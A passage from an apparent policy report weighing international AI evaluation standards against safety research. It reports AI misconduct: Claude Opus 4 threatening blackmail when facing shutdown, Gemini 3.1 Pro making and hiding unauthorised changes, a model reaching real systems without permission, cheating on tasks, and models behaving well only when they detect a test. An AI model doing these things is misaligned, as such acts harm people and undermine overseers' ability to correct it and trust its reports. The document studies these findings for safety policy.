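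*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, addresses such conflicts. It says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and that no payment should depend on their findings. It also calls for each company to host several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. Using several evaluators makes it harder for a company to influence the result. But if each uses its own method, their reports again become difficult to compare, so they will need to agree on some common procedures.

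Trusted evaluators could still give a handful of American companies much of the assurance they need, and sooner than an international standard could. They can do less between countries. Even the Trump administration was suspicious of the best-qualified American evaluators because of their supposed ideological leanings, and a Chinese laboratory has even more reason to distrust them. An internationally accepted measure would therefore add most between the United States and China. But each government may also be tempted to race ahead while the other holds back, in which case they would need enforcement as well.

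### Whether agreement would achieve more than research

Even if a common measure would help rivals to restrain themselves, research might do more for safety. In the game, a measure changes what a company believes about its rival, and research makes joint restraint more valuable. A company might put the chance that its rival will hold back at 60 per cent, but need more than 67 per cent to hold back itself. An inspection could change its decision by raising its estimate above 67 per cent, and better research could do so by lowering the chance it needs to 50 per cent. The argument contains no reason to think that the inspection would be easier to achieve than the research.

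Jacob Steinhardt argues in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance* that people with strong technical skills can currently do the most good by building technology that makes governance possible. He ranks this above both technical work that ignores governance and policy work cut off from technical solutions. He says commercial pressure ultimately decides what happens to safety work inside a company, so someone has to change the incentives from outside.

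Better measurement is one way to make coordination easier. Oil and gas companies leaked large amounts of methane until infrared imaging made the leaks visible from space. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the European Union has required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels. Methods that take less labour matter as well. METR often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations, and Steinhardt wants to automate more of the testing. Because companies worry that inspectors will expose their secrets, he also wants to build secure computing systems that let an auditor analyse a model without being able to copy it.

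Harmonisation could reduce the work further. Suppose ten countries each spend six person-months evaluating the same model, 60 in total. If one country did the evaluation by an agreed method and the other nine each spent half a person-month checking it, the total would fall to 10.5. But a fault in the agreed method would mislead all ten countries, whereas separate tests might have exposed it.

Cheap oversight can also be superficial. A reader who commented on Steinhardt's article had tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus and found their answers easy to read, but the reasoning behind them almost impossible to trace or challenge. The reader feared a system that appeared accountable but had little substance. Methane is also easier to measure than deception, because a satellite can detect the gas directly, while a tester has to infer deception from a model's behaviour. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is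 less obvious what to measure in AI than in climate change.

Steinhardt's ranking supports work on measurement more than work on harmonisation. He advises building tools, and a diplomat could not use that advice as a reason to begin talks before the tools exist. The methane example began with a better instrument, which the European Union could write into its own import rules without waiting for every producer country to agree. Steinhardt also has a stake in the conclusion, though this does not make him wrong. He works with Transluce, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, and recommends it as a place to work.

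Another argument for common measures is that they would help safety researchers build on each other's work. If one laboratory's monitor catches 90 per cent of attempted sabotage and another's catches 80 per cent, the second may still be better if its researchers staged subtler attempts. If both monitors were tested on the same attempts, other researchers could see which one to improve.

Many results are currently hard to combine. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers or users. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute found many of these studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. A control would show, for instance, whether a model misbehaves as often when it has nothing to gain. Researchers can add such controls without an international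 agreement, and they can share tests online.

A popular test can also narrow research. In *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, Chowdhury and Kumar argue that leaderboards amplify Goodhart's law. Safety researchers might improve only the monitors that do well on the shared set of sabotage attempts.

Some research also depends on changing the test along the way. In a study at Anthropic, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. They closed off one alternative after another until the model threatened to expose the affair. A fixed procedure would have made the result easier to compare with others, but the researchers might never have found it.

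## The argument that research must come first

By September 2026 much of the debate about slowing AI down had turned to outside evaluators, who would verify companies' promises and audit their safety policies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, saw value in those roles but worried that people were "putting the cart before the horse". No settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

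This worry leads to an argument for putting research first. Standardising a test is useful only to the extent that the test is valid. The properties that matter most, above all whether a model is aligned, have no valid test, and only research can produce one. Countries that negotiate a common alignment test now would therefore have no valid test to agree on.

A separate argument, which would hold even if such a test existed, is that measuring a hazard does not remove it. If no safeguard works, even a perfect measure accepted by every country can only show that the safeguards fail.

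The validity argument supports research on tests, and the second argument supports research on safeguards. Someone could accept one and reject the other, and a funder who accepted both would still have to divide the money between the two kinds of research.

### What the tests measure

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking what any safety test actually measured and what claims that supports. One common measure of safety is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, a model could score well in conversations about suicide by refusing every question while failing to direct anyone towards human help. Because the score measures refusals and not whether users are any safer, countries that agreed to use it could get comparable figures for the wrong property.

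In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at how common such weaknesses are. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences using keywords and an AI model. A team of 29 experts then reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

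About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about two in five benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The choice of questions can also make a benchmark score misleading. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

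The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The papers also date from 2024 or earlier and come from research conferences, so the figures may not describe the private tests that companies and governments now run.

Research alone cannot fix all of these faults. Bean and colleagues found that alignment benchmarks often target properties, such as "harmlessness", whose definitions are contested. Somebody has to choose a definition, and a standards committee may be better placed to do that than a laboratory. But only research can then show whether a test predicts harmless behaviour.

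### A good test wears out

METR's time-horizon test is better founded than most, because METR paid programmers to do the tasks and timed them. But by early 2026 its results for the best models were imprecise. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. If countries had agreed to restrict models with a horizon above 24 hours, that estimate could not have shown whether the model exceeded the limit.

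Joel Becker of METR told Lee that having one more or one fewer task in the collection might have moved the estimate, which he remembered as about 14 and a half hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR could add longer ones, but it pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to do it.

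Later models became too capable for the test to measure well. In February and March, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published it as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A summary of the findings, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), puts the time horizon of later agents at two days or more and describes the test as saturated. It adds that 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. Cheating reveals something about a model, but it doesn't show that the model can do the task.

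By June METR was citing a different kind of test, MirrorCode, which it built with Epoch AI. It requires agents to recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code. METR (2026) reported that agents could already complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. A standard tied to the older test would have been out of date within months.

This shows that capability tests need continuing research. It is weaker evidence that research must come before agreement, because the main problem with the old test was that it no longer had enough hard questions, and METR knew what kind of question it needed next.

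A harder problem is that METR's tasks are well defined and easy to check, while much real work is neither. Lee expects a growing gap between the abilities people can measure and the ones they care about. METR attached a similar caution to its November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the speed-up might apply to well-specified tasks but not to "messy" ones.

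### Telling good behaviour from good acting

Alignment is harder to test than ability. A model may behave well because it is aligned or because it has detected that it is being tested, and its score would be the same in either case.

Recent models notice more often that they are being tested. Anthropic uses interpretability tools to look for internal signs that a model regards a situation as a test and that this affects a real choice it makes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were 32, 35 and 36 per cent.

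cheema objects that Anthropic did not report how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. A model might turn down a bribe because it suspects a test, or accept one because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. Both would count towards the 43 per cent. Two institutes could run these audits in exactly the same way and still not know how far to trust a good result.

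Anthropic could produce the figure only because interpretability researchers had found ways to read some of what happens inside a model. This supports the claim that better measures of alignment will come from research.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts to assess the danger as a whole. It argues in stages that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing controls would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in its previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

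In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR responded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

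The outside reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but redacted nothing. If a company with full access to its own models cannot yet measure alignment in a way that qualified outsiders trust, negotiators of a shared standard have no method to copy.

Even finding out what models have already done can be difficult. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude, during hacking tests, might have reached the internet by mistake. It found three in which the model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.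 More effort solved that problem because the evidence was in the records, but no record shows what a model would do in a situation it has not yet met.

### Training on something like the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, provide some of the clearest evidence that a standard test of alignment could reward the wrong thing. They wanted to stop the kind of blackmail that Anthropic had seen from Claude Opus 4 in its test with fictional emails. They used three "honeypot" tests, which tempt a model to misbehave, in this case by blackmailing somebody, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

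Researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on cases like the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure, then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15 per cent.

The researchers then improved the answers by adding instructions, when generating the transcripts, that led the AI to reason about its values. They removed those instructions before training. The new model learned from examples that explained why the AI was behaving well, and it misbehaved far less often when tempted.

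| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which it also explains its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

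The last two models look equally safe on the honeypot tests alone. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests did not improve the audit results, while the model that had learned to give advice did better. Its training examples looked quite unlike the tests, because in them a user faced the dilemma and the AI helped the user think it through.

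The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on cases like the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues call training on such cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. If countries had adopted the honeypot tests as their common standard, with a pass mark of 5 per cent, models from both kinds of training would have passed. A government looking only at the scores could not have told which model was safer.

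Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this. The training scenarios were new and resembled the tests only in structure, and companies would have to know at least roughly what behaviour a legal standard covered.

The finding has some limits. The experiments used older and mostly smaller models, and Anthropic was studying its own products. The method that generalised better also needed only about a twenty-eighth as much data, so a company would not necessarily choose the worse one. But the researchers could tell it was better only because they had kept a second set of tests out of training.

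The study also shows that safety research can work. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The quality of the examples also mattered, as misbehaviour rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution.

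Later work found failures that the old tests did not cover. In one setting, Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, while several later models never did so in the original test. But Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that a follow-up study that year found other kinds of misconduct. In one simulated research project, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 19 of 20 runs and hid 11 of them. A single international score would be a general safety ranking, and the researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios chosen to reveal failures, could not support one.

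### What a pass is worth

A hypothetical example shows how these problems make a test less useful. Suppose 10 per cent of the models submitted to a regulator are dangerously misaligned. As designed, the test catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly fails 5 per cent of the sound ones. In the second row of the table, half of the misaligned models that would have failed recognise the test and behave well. In the third, every developer has trained its models on cases similar to those in the test, so 99 per cent of all models pass.

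| | Misaligned models that pass | Sound models that pass | Chance that a model is misaligned if it passes | Chance that it is misaligned if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as designed | 20% | 95% | 2.3% | 64% |
| Some models recognise the test | 60% | 95% | 6.6% | 47% |
| Developers train on similar cases | 99% | 99% | 10% | 10% |

In the third row, the risk after a pass is the same as it was before the test. If ten countries harmonise their procedures and accept each other's results, every number in the table stays the same. All ten governments would then hold a certificate that gives no evidence of safety, and some might become less cautious because of it.

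The second row is more encouraging. Passing that test is weak evidence of safety, but failing it raises the chance of misalignment from 10 per cent to 47 per cent. Countries could use such a test as a common warning, provided the standard said that a failure triggers an investigation and a pass earns no exemption from other safeguards. Companies would probably resist this, since a bad result would hurt them and a good one would bring them little benefit.

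### Measuring ability first

In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. A model that cannot carry out a dangerous plan poses little threat, even if it is misaligned. Countries could therefore harmonise tests of hacking or autonomous research now and leave alignment until researchers know how to measure it.

This is a good reason to reject the validity argument as a case against all harmonisation. The argument applies in full only to properties that nobody can yet measure.

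However, limited ability stops being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and it is not easy to judge when this has happened. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. By August Anthropic's best task-based tests of that ability had saturated. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR then agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

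A capable, misaligned model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's argument about misalignment begins with the claim that strong hidden abilities are unlikely, but the first limitation it lists is that these abilities may be stronger than the company thinks. Testers can measure a weaker model's abilities without knowing much about alignment, but before they can trust a stronger model's low score, they may need to know that it is performing as well as it can, which is partly a question about alignment. Capability standards are therefore less reliable for stronger models, where they are needed more.

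### Waiting for a mature science

Calls for better science date back to at least January 2024, when Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* warned that AI testing was still more an art than a science. It cited a study in which small changes to the format of a question moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and an estimate by Anthropic that changing the answer labels from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could move a score by about 5 points.

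Apollo Research expected the field to develop in stages, and compared it to aviation:

| Stage | Aviation | What testers can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Early 20th century | Basic terms and exploratory research |
| Maturing | About 1920 to 1950 | Informal agreement on good practice |
| Mature | After about 1960 | Formal standards with statistical confidence |

On this account, a field is mature enough to support detailed laws only when its researchers can say what a test measures, how much of a system's possible behaviour it covers, and how well it predicts the behaviour of later systems.

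Other researchers tried to define a good test more directly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed four criteria, and thought that many proposed evaluations failed all of them:

- Researchers can measure the property with scientific rigour.
- The result is informative over a wide range of ability, not just near one threshold.
- The test concerns an ability that is clearly worrying, such as hacking or deception.
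- It leads to a useful response.

The Epoch Capabilities Index does well on the second criterion but less well on the third, because a high general score is not in itself alarming. The honeypot tests do well on the third but less well on the second, because they measure plainly worrying behaviour but can't show any further improvement once a model scores zero. The last criterion matters most for an international standard, because countries might spend years agreeing on a number and then find that they hadn't agreed what to do about it. Ngo thought it was often more valuable to work out the response than to build another test.

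He also regarded building evaluations as scientific research, in which a few pieces of work are worth far more than the rest. If he is right, agreeing early on an average test could do a lot of harm, because the standard might draw attention and money away from a much better test.

The science of AI measurement has progressed unevenly. *Declare and Justify* (2024) asked developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, such as that results from current models reveal something about future ones. Four months later, *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) still found no agreed definition of a good evaluation of dangerous abilities.

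*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check of validity. Tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another more than with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test followed reading scores more closely than other mathematics scores, it would probably be measuring the wrong thing. This method is promising for capability but less reliable for alignment, where five tests might agree only because the model had recognised all five as tests.

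Aviation also offers a reason not to wait for the science to mature. The United States passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, more than three decades before statistical analysis began, by Apollo Research's account, to support safety standards. People can make useful rules with imperfect measures, particularly if they revise the rules as they learn. But an AI model might detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, which an aeroplane does not do. Regulators also learned from crashes where their standards were wrong, whereas a misaligned model might do no visible harm until it was powerful enough for its first serious failure to be a catastrophe.

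Another reply is that research depends on measurement. Without the honeypot tests, Kutasov and colleagues would not have known that their first attempt had barely worked, and without the separate audits they might have chosen the wrong method. Postponing all measurement until alignment research has succeeded makes little sense, because nobody could tell without measurement when it had succeeded.

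That reply supports building better tests, but not necessarily harmonising them. Anthropic's researchers made their comparison inside one company without asking another country to accept the result. They also needed to change the tests freely and keep some out of training. For this kind of work, a common standard may be less useful than varied tests that developers have not seen.

### Measuring is not fixing

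Suppose researchers do produce a valid test of alignment, every country adopts it, and the first frontier model tested fails. The developer still has to choose whether to repair the model, hold it back or release it anyway.

Again with invented numbers, suppose that 10 per cent of new models would cause a disaster and that the test identifies every one. Let f be the chance that a safeguard repairs a dangerous model, and s the chance that the developer holds it back if no repair works. The risk that remains for each new model is:

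10% × (1 − f) × (1 − s)

Even with a perfect measure, the risk is still 10 per cent if there is no chance that a safeguard works or that the model is held back. A safeguard that works half the time reduces the risk to 5 per cent. So does a 50 per cent chance of holding the model back, even if no safeguard exists, and the two together reduce it to 2.5 per cent. A developer could also get the risk down to 5 per cent by applying the safeguard to every model without testing any of them. Research can therefore reduce the risk without a common measure, whereas the measure reduces it only if somebody has a safeguard or is willing to hold the model back. In practice, though, the developer would need some kind of test to find out whether the safeguard worked.

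The quality of the available safeguards is therefore crucial. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. He adds that penalising cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly, and that no existing fix is dependable yet. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

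Anthropic's researchers are more positive about present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considered most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues are also encouraged by their results, but do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Even on this more hopeful view, a reliable common measure might soon show that stronger models are dangerous before anyone knows how to fix them.

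Christiano wants work on transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination to begin immediately, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. If no fix is dependable, stopping development matters more, and measurements can help justify it.

Anthropic has done something like this. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says the company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then it offered them to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. He was defending his company against criticism, but the delay is a matter of record.

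The case shows that a company can hold back a model because of its measured abilities before a full safeguard exists. It also shows that one company can do this without an international standard, at least when the delay lasts a few months and the company can afford it. A common measure would help more if several rivals had to stop together, but they would still need either a safeguard that allowed them to resume or the will to keep waiting. Anthropic's delay ended when its safeguards improved. If they had not, it would have had to withhold the model indefinitely or release it anyway, even with a more widely accepted test.

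## How long agreement takes and how much time there is

International agreement is slow. People who want common measurement standards can argue that countries should therefore start at once, while people who would rather fund research can argue that an agreement will come too late to matter. To choose between them, a government needs to know how long agreements take, whether research is faster, and how soon the most dangerous systems may arrive.

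### Twenty months to a first document

The Network began in November 2024 and completed its first best-practice guidance 20 months later, in July 2026. By February 2026 its members had agreed on eight general principles, and the AI Security Institute announced that it would lead the work of turning them into detailed guidance. That work took about five of the 20 months.

The result was *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It covers tests that a computer grades, often with another language model, and explains how to choose an existing test, run it and look for errors. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) also advises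 evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods.

The Network left out:

- how to build a new test or interpret a result;
- attempts to get past a model's safeguards (red-teaming);
- tests of AI agents;
- expert judgements of whether a model can do specialised work;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, compared with an internet search, for example;
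- open-world evaluations, which use long, realistic tasks outside a fixed benchmark.

The members sensibly chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. But most of the worries in the earlier sections fall under the exclusions. A model that breaks into company networks is an agent, and a blackmail test measures how a model tends to behave.

The guidance also doesn't settle the disagreement over the 2024 reading test. The Network advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but how far they should standardise the prompts depends on the purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The American, British and Singaporean institutes could therefore follow the guidance and still publish three different scores, though readers could at least see why they differed.

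The members have made progress on two of the five things that countries could harmonise: vocabulary and part of the test procedure. They have not agreed on a metric, a threshold, or whether to accept each other's results. They plan to turn to agents next, according to the AI Security Institute. If that takes another five months or so, the Network will look much faster than its first 20 months suggest. But testing agents involves harder questions, such as which tools to provide and how to isolate the test from real systems.

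### ISO/IEC 42119-8

A slower project, ISO/IEC 42119-8, includes China. It is a planned document on testing generative AI from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The committee discussed it in Singapore in April 2026. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that more than 35 national standards bodies attended, including those of the United States and China, and that Singapore had proposed it to make test results easier to reproduce and compare.

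The vote on whether to start the ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 project closed on 10 June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a page from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. The German standards body, DIN, gives 12 September 2025 as the starting date in *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*. In mid-2026, a year after the vote, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, which means that ISO had registered the work and a working group had prepared a draft. ISO's stages run from 10, for a proposal, to 60, for publication.

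According to IDM, the process usually takes several years. If this one took three years from September 2025, ISO would publish the document in September 2028.

Even then, the committee's document would be a technical specification, which ISO uses instead of a full international standard when a subject is still developing or full agreement is not yet possible. It covers systems that take a written prompt and return text, so it may not help much with agents. But it does include red-teaming and the interpretation of results, both of which the Network left out.

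### When a law waits for its standards

Late standards can hold up a law, as the EU's AI Act shows. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's technical standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. The Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until the standards and other support were ready. The rules would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and by August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

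December 2027 is four and a half years after the request, and the EU had advantages that a global agreement would lack, including shared laws, a budget and a single authority that could set a deadline. Its experience supports starting early, but it also shows a danger in making safety rules depend on a standard, because a government that could have imposed a rough rule in 2026 may have to wait for a precise one.

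### How fast the models are improving

If AI progress is speeding up, more of it happens while an agreement is being reached than the calendar time suggests. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The table converts the time agreements take into months of progress at the old rate. The last row uses the illustrative three-year process for ISO.

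| Process | Calendar months | Progress at 1.3 times the old rate | At twice the old rate | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network, from principles to guidance | 5 | 6.5 | 10 | 15 |
| The Network, from founding to guidance | 20 | 26 | 40 | 60 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, if it takes three years | 36 | 47 | 72 | 108 |

At twice the old rate of progress, AI models would advance as much during the three-year process as they once did in six years. A test that negotiators chose at the start would be applied to those more advanced models when ISO published it.

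The main public evidence, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts progress at 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate (95 per cent confidence interval). According to passages quoted by thezvi, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

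Outsiders can't check much of this without the evidence Anthropic redacted, and one sceptic complained that the report "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team.

The rate also depends on the metric. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at an earlier change, the arrival of reasoning models. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three metrics, but a fourth showed no acceleration. Governments using different metrics could therefore disagree about how long they had to reach an agreement.

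### Forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

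They used several methods:

| Method | Forecast for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste, meaning judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help with software research for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
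| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

These forecasts are close together but not independent, because they draw on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if the company is unusual, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledge that the modelling may contain errors.

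The size of the revision is another reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November was less than 4 per cent. Lifland's own median moved three years in three months, from about 2030 to 2027. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already brought forward the group's forecast for an easier milestone, the automation of software engineering, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both revisions were towards earlier dates, so the group may still be too slow to accept fast progress. But after such a large and rapid change, the forecast could also move back.

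Others expect a longer wait. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety think the most extreme risks are still a few years away, rather than a few months.

### If the forecasts are several years too early

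If a superhuman AI researcher arrived at the end of 2031 instead of 2027, countries would have about five years from now. In that time, the Network could complete three more documents even at its original pace, and ISO could publish its specification and review it once, so agreement could come soon enough to matter. But countries would also have less reason to hurry. If a standard takes three years, they could spend the first two years researching what to measure.

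If the forecast for 2027 is right, a standard that takes three years will miss the deadline, and only quicker agreements can help.

A simple calculation shows how much the forecast matters to this choice. Let q be the chance that dangerous systems arrive before a slow standard is ready. Suppose that the slow standard is useless if they do, while a quick agreement helps in either case. For the same effort, the slow standard is the better choice only if, once ready, it is worth more than this many times as much as the quick one:

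1 ÷ (1 − q)

| Chance that dangerous systems arrive first | How many times more valuable the slow standard must be |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |

Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of an early arrival from 80 to 20 per cent should therefore demand only a quarter as much from the slow standard. This is a big change, but the same discount applies to a research programme that needs three years.

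Research may not be ready in time either. Lifland and colleagues do not think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, so they want the whole industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. Their forecasts assume that nobody does this. If countries did agree to a pause, there would be more time for both research and standards. People who expect dangerous AI in 2027 therefore have a reason to want some agreement urgently, but a pause on all frontier training might need far less measurement than a limit set at a particular level of ability.

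### What rivals could agree on

The United States and China have recently agreed more easily on principles than on details. After a summit in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, both countries should keep AI "always under human control". A tester could not use either phrase to decide whether a model complied.

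Incident reports are probably the easiest thing for the two countries to standardise. Both would benefit from a warning that an AI agent had escaped from a test and was attacking computers, and neither would have to reveal the abilities of its best model. They would need common terms and a scale of severity, but not a common test. They could also work through the ISO committee, which both already attend, to agree on general rules for documenting tests, since such rules give neither side much of an advantage.

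Tests of dangerous abilities will be harder to agree on. To reproduce another country's result, testers need its questions, tools and methods, but the same material could help someone build a weapon or train a model to pass the tests. According to the AI Security Institute, Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for sensitive data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. These exceptions cover many of the tests that governments care about most. Members of the Network may be willing to share such material privately, but the United States and China probably won't share it with each other.

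Thresholds are likely to be the hardest to agree on, because they determine who has to stop. A country whose best model is just below a proposed limit will lose more by agreeing than one whose best model is well below it. Negotiators might do better to choose the limit before anyone knows which company will reach it first, though at the present pace they may have little time to do so.

On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Leaders could sign it without agreeing on a single test, but they would still have to decide what the independent checkers should look for. If Lifland and colleagues are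 right, they might be deciding this in the same year that a superhuman AI researcher arrives.

### How early choices last

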